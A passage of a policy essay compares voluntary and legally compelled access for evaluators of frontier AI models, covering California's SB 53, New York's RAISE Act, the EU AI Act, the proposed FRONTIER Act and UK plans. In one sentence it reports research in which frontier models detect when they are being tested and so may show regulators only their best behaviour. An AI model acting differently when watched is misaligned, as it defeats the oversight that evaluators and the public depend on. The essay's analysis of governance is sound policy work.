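Developers who never joined reduce what evaluators can examine, however reliable the other developers are. If two of them are added to the five, the chance that evaluators can examine every frontier developer is zero in every row of the table, and average coverage falls from 90% to 64%. A law could bring in a domestic company that had never volunteered, but it would be harder to enforce against a foreign one, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

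Any alternative would have to meet a very high standard by this measure. If a law cut the yearly chance of an interruption at each of the five developers from 10% to 2%, and the interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in three years would still be 26%.

### When permission gives more than the law does

The best practical objection to the argument is that developers have voluntarily shown evaluators things that no law yet requires them to show. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data is the clearest example. Even Rost, who doesn't defend voluntary commitments, accepts that the frontier laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. According to Just Security, the frontier AI laws of California and New York require disclosure but don't let regulators halt a release or demand substantive safeguards. An evaluator with only the access required by law would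 learn less than METR did.

The objection is right about the present, but it compares the best voluntary access with some of the first laws on the subject. Legal oversight can go much deeper, as it does in older fields. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It examines evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards, and Rost gives the agency his top rating for accountability. But most of those devices do one narrow task, so regulators would find frontier models harder to examine.

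A legal minimum might also lead developers to share less voluntarily. Once a statute lists what a company must hand over, its lawyers may advise against handing over anything else. Braithwaite's work on punitive regulators makes this a reasonable fear. A developer that wants customers' trust might still give more than the law demands, but a government that legislates should expect to lose some voluntary access and should check that what it gains is worth more.

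The other serious objection is that law is less permanent than the argument assumes. Rost's survey gives many examples. By early 2025, a few months before the deadline, only three of the EU's 27 members had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires, and the EU later deferred some of the Act's main obligations. The American medical regulator has lost about 15% of its staff. Any country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Violations that inspectors find can also go unpunished for decades, as Iran's did.

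Industry can capture a law while it is being written. Rost reports complaints that companies had better access than civil society groups to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A law can also let companies decide how much it constrains them. The EU's Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, but Just Security objects that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies by how much, so each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

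These examples show that a legal duty is not a guarantee, but it still has advantages over a promise. A government that leaves the nuclear treaty has to give three months' notice, which gives other governments time to respond. A legislature that repeals a law has to vote in public. A developer can stop supplying models in an afternoon, without any announcement. But a regulator can neglect to enforce a law as quietly as a developer can send fewer records. Law therefore has a larger advantage over a promise when a party withdraws openly than when oversight is gradually neglected.

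Neither law nor permission solves every problem of oversight. Rost cites research in which frontier models could detect testing with up to 80% accuracy, so a regulator with full legal access might still see only a model's best behaviour. He also admits that his comparison can't show whether voluntary commitments rate poorly because they are voluntary or because they cover the most capable and least understood systems. If the second explanation is right, making them compulsory would help less than the argument implies.

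These objections show that oversight by permission can count as governance. Voluntary access has uncovered real weaknesses, developers have fixed some of them, and for now some evaluators learn more by invitation than any statute would let them. Oversight that rests on permission alone is a good way to learn about developers that are willing to be examined, but the public can't rely on it to restrain a developer that is unwilling. A long record of cooperation changes this only if it includes occasions when the developer would have benefited from refusing. Such oversight counts as governance to the extent that something outside the developer's control makes a refusal both visible and damaging to the developer.

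## Replacing permission with obligation

Contracts, customers and laws can all impose consequences on a developer that refuses oversight. They differ mainly in what the developer has to do to get out of the obligation.

| Instrument | How a developer gets out | Pressure it resists best | Pressure that can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Pays damages or waits for it to expire | Changes of staff | Commercial pressure |
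| Condition on public purchasing | Stops selling to the government | Commercial pressure, if the government is a large customer | Political conflict |
| Law enforcing the company's own framework | Rewrites the framework | Changes of staff | Commercial pressure |
| Mandatory reporting | Hides the incident and risks a penalty | Restructuring | Changes of staff, if nobody left would recognize an incident |
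| Right of access | Breaks the law or leaves the market | Commercial pressure | Political conflict |
| Power to delay or stop a model | Wins in court or leaves the market | Commercial pressure | Political conflict |

### Contracts and public purchasing

Contracts are the easiest obligations to set up because they don't require legislation. Suppose a developer signed a three-year contract to give AISI every model it planned to sell, 30 days before launch. A new chief executive or owner would inherit the contract and have little doubt about what it required.

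Enforcing such a contract would be harder. Courts normally award money for the loss that a breach causes, and a government tester that doesn't get access to a model can hardly prove a financial loss. The contract would have to let a court order the developer to hand over the model, or set a payment for breach so large that a month's head start wouldn't be worth it. The developer would also have to agree to these terms, and it has little reason to do so while looser ones earn it the same goodwill.

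A University of Surrey paper on the June export order advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

A government can also refuse to buy from developers that don't submit to testing. This is quick because ministries already attach conditions to their purchases, but a developer can avoid the testing by giving up the sales. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 and still sold shares that autumn at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. Officials can also use this power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits.

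### What California and New York enforce

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

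The law stops a developer from secretly breaking its framework, but not from changing it. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless certain filters are in place, and the filters aren't ready by the launch date. Launching anyway would break the law, but the developer could comply by deleting the requirement the day before and publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public could learn of the change after the launch. The law lists subjects that every framework must cover, so the developer can't drop the topic altogether, but it sets no minimum standard.

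In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent it. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A developer can therefore put its most ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

Vague wording also gives developers a way to avoid obligations. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

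The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than two hours' revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year. Only the attorney general can seek it. A lawsuit that exposed internal documents would probably worry a developer more than the fine. California sued OpenAI in November over the summer's incidents, but a lawsuit filed after the harm doesn't give testers access beforehand.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after securing amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It is still stricter in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.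 The office may matter more than the fines, because its staff will be responsible for reading the frameworks.

The Trump administration wants to override state laws like these. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it.

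### Rights of access and the power to stop a model

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would partly close the rewriting loophole. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, describes the bill's tiers. Large developers would publish a framework, and auditors would check every year whether they followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework, "followed as written", kept catastrophic risk acceptable.

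In the pathogen example, a developer could still delete the requirement for filters, but a verifier could then find the framework inadequate. The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would recreate some of the problems of invited evaluators, although the bill has rules on conflicts of interest. The bill would also override some state laws.

The European Union already has a right of access to general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers and test the models itself or through experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $150 million.

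Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. Under a purely voluntary scheme, it would then have had no obligations, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

However, the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval before a launch. It applies to models on the European market, so it is hard to use against a model that a developer uses only internally. The Commission may also be slow to enforce it. After opening proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years to fine the company for obstructing researchers, and its powers over AI models are only four months old.

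A 2025 Senate bill would give American testers access to AI models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not sell a model without taking part in the testing. Violators would be fined for each day they did not comply, which suits the purpose because the penalty grows with the commercial advantage of delay.

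The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard is hard to meet, but the annual audits and licensed verifiers would give the government milder steps to try first.

A power to delay a release also depends on the agency's ability to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a launch, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline.

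Suppose five developers each launch six models a year and each test occupies a team for four weeks. Testing would then take 120 team-weeks a year, which three teams could handle on average. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on a single day in September. Testing those models would occupy all three teams, and a fourth model launched that week could reach the public untested.

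None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that a presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. After November's elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and for attaching rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

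### Britain's postponed law

Britain's government has promised a law on frontier AI since 2024 but still hasn't introduced one. Labour's manifesto that year pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that followed, which set out the government's legislative plans, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In January 2025 ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult on it shortly and to put AISI on a statutory footing (SCL, 2025, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

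The UK AI safety bill would have made companies honour their voluntary agreements to submit models for testing. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying it to please the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the bill.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave MPs the government's reasons for keeping testing voluntary on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had a statute that gave it models before release. Britain was already testing closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, even though none of them trained its models in the country. He credited this to the institute's expertise and asked why Britain should abandon a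 method that worked, but he didn't rule out a statute. He added that Britain has no legal authority over the capable open models coming from China, and argued that it had to become more resilient because it couldn't contain them.

This case for caution was reasonable in July. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models but called Britain's access "very tenuous". By September AISI had missed Mythos 5.1, which weakened the argument that the existing method worked.

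A British statute couldn't have made the White House change its position. But if the law had barred Anthropic and OpenAI from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, the companies would have had a commercial reason to argue Britain's case in Washington.

The day after Narayan's evidence, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) described a similar warning to MPs about access to advanced AI in general. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute published a report calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but thought AISI was cut off from anyone who could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).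 A right of access alone would not solve that problem, because AISI could examine every model and still be unable to stop a dangerous one from going on sale.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the fullest British proposal. It identifies ten gaps. Four concern what outsiders can learn: Britain has no legal right to examine models, no independent verification of developers' claims, no required safety evidence before release, and no mandatory reporting of incidents. Three concern the state's control: it has too little power over internal training and use, no power to halt a deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open models. The other three are the lack of a definition of unacceptable harm, poor routes to compensation, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

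The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a deployment, and suspend a service. A developer would have to undergo a new assessment if a system's abilities, safeguards or uses changed significantly. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

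This division of labour is the best part of the plan. California lets companies set their own thresholds, and even the EU leaves them a lot of room to decide how much risk is too much. Under the committee's plan, a developer could rewrite its own framework without changing the legal threshold, which ministers would set. But the plan doesn't yet contain any thresholds, and writing them may be the hardest part.

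Other parliamentarians want different laws. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single statutory oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Peers proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government rejected this power because "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and because blocking a model at home wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is a fair objection to a kill switch, but it is a poor reason to reject a right of access, which would be useful even if Britain could never stop the model.

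The government has moved a little. Narayan said in August that it would consider compulsory testing if circumstances changed, according to ITPro's *Reports*, and officials are looking at "targeted interventions". But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. On 30 November Burnham proposed international agreement on four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He hopes world leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports. The summit is a year away, and twelve days before Burnham's proposal the Commons committee had warned that pursuing an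 international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### Two proposals from developers

On the day Burnham spoke, the heads of two American developers published their own plans. Amodei's was an outline for legislation. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already called for mandatory testing covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

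InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the five parts of the November outline. Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

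The waiting period would do more to give testers time than to slow AI down, because it would delay a developer by less than its own length. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to build with the newest model's help, and work goes half as fast with the older one. During a 90-day wait, the developer would do 45 days' worth of work, so the project would take 225 days, a quarter longer. A 60-day wait would stretch it to 210 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial would stretch it to 187, only 4% longer.

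Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

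They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

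A shared metric is attractive because an agreement between rivals breaks down when they can't see each other cheat. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, while offering to collaborate, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could therefore use more reinforcement learning to make its models more capable while staying within a perplexity limit.

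OpenAI's limits would remain voluntary unless a government adopted them. Any laboratory could leave the agreement or refuse to join, and antitrust law might restrict how the others could punish it. Amodei's rules would be compulsory only if Congress passed them. Until then, Anthropic's waiting period and embedded evaluators are as voluntary as OpenAI's offers. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public, which is also a good argument against OpenAI's plan. But OpenAI doesn't oppose legislation. In September it called for mandatory safety requirements with independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

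David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Trump had made a similar point in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The worry is that rules written by the richest companies will keep out poorer ones. If testing costs $100 million a year, it takes 2% of a company's revenue of $5 billion, but 20% of a revenue of $500 million. Amuseonx adds that a shortage of qualified assessors could harm a new laboratory as much as a ban, because the laboratory may run out of money while waiting for an appointment.

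The details of the plan count against the strongest version of this charge. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter ones. An industry trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also notes that Amodei presents the five parts as a minimum. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and data centres for China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, while some rivals would have to start from nothing. Congress can reduce the danger by setting high revenue thresholds, like those in the FRONTIER Act, and by paying for more assessors.

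Some members of Congress think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and that Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting his and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

### What obligation cannot fix

A country can enforce its laws only against companies its courts can reach. Britain can fine a developer that sells there or keep its product off the market, but it can't search an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou. AISI can test Chinese open models without anyone's permission, but only after release, when no regulator can recall the copies. A legal right of access therefore adds little for these models, and only the Chinese government could block their release.

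Governments can also be unreliable. In June the US government cut off its allies' access to two models and told its own testing centre to stop publishing. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that in July Burnham abolished the department that had handled AI policy, three years after a predecessor created it, and moved much of its work to the centre of government. The reorganisation may turn out well, but developers and testers had to get used to new officials in the middle of a difficult year.

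Legislation can limit some of the damage by requiring an agency to publish its findings and giving companies a right of appeal. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow administrative review and limited court review of emergency restrictions. However, no statute can ensure that a government will enforce it vigorously.

Testing expertise is scarce, and governments can pass a law requiring tests much faster than they can train people to run them. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If the US, the EU and the UK all required deep testing at once, they would compete for the same few hundred people, both with one another and with developers that pay far more. Governments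 could save work by sharing results, but that requires trust between allies, which suffered in 2026.

Compulsion may also make developers less candid. An engineer who talks to AISI today can volunteer a strange result, knowing that AISI can't fine her employer. If it could, a lawyer would probably join the call. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI should stay a technical body and not become a regulator, and the Commons committee's plan also keeps the technical body separate from the regulator.

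Separating AISI from the regulator helps only if the rules on sharing information are right. Developers would treat the two as one body if AISI passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would know only what companies chose to report. A British law could take a middle course, as the nuclear operators' INPO does, and give AISI a written list of the findings it must pass on. Engineers would then know before speaking to AISI which findings could lead to a penalty.
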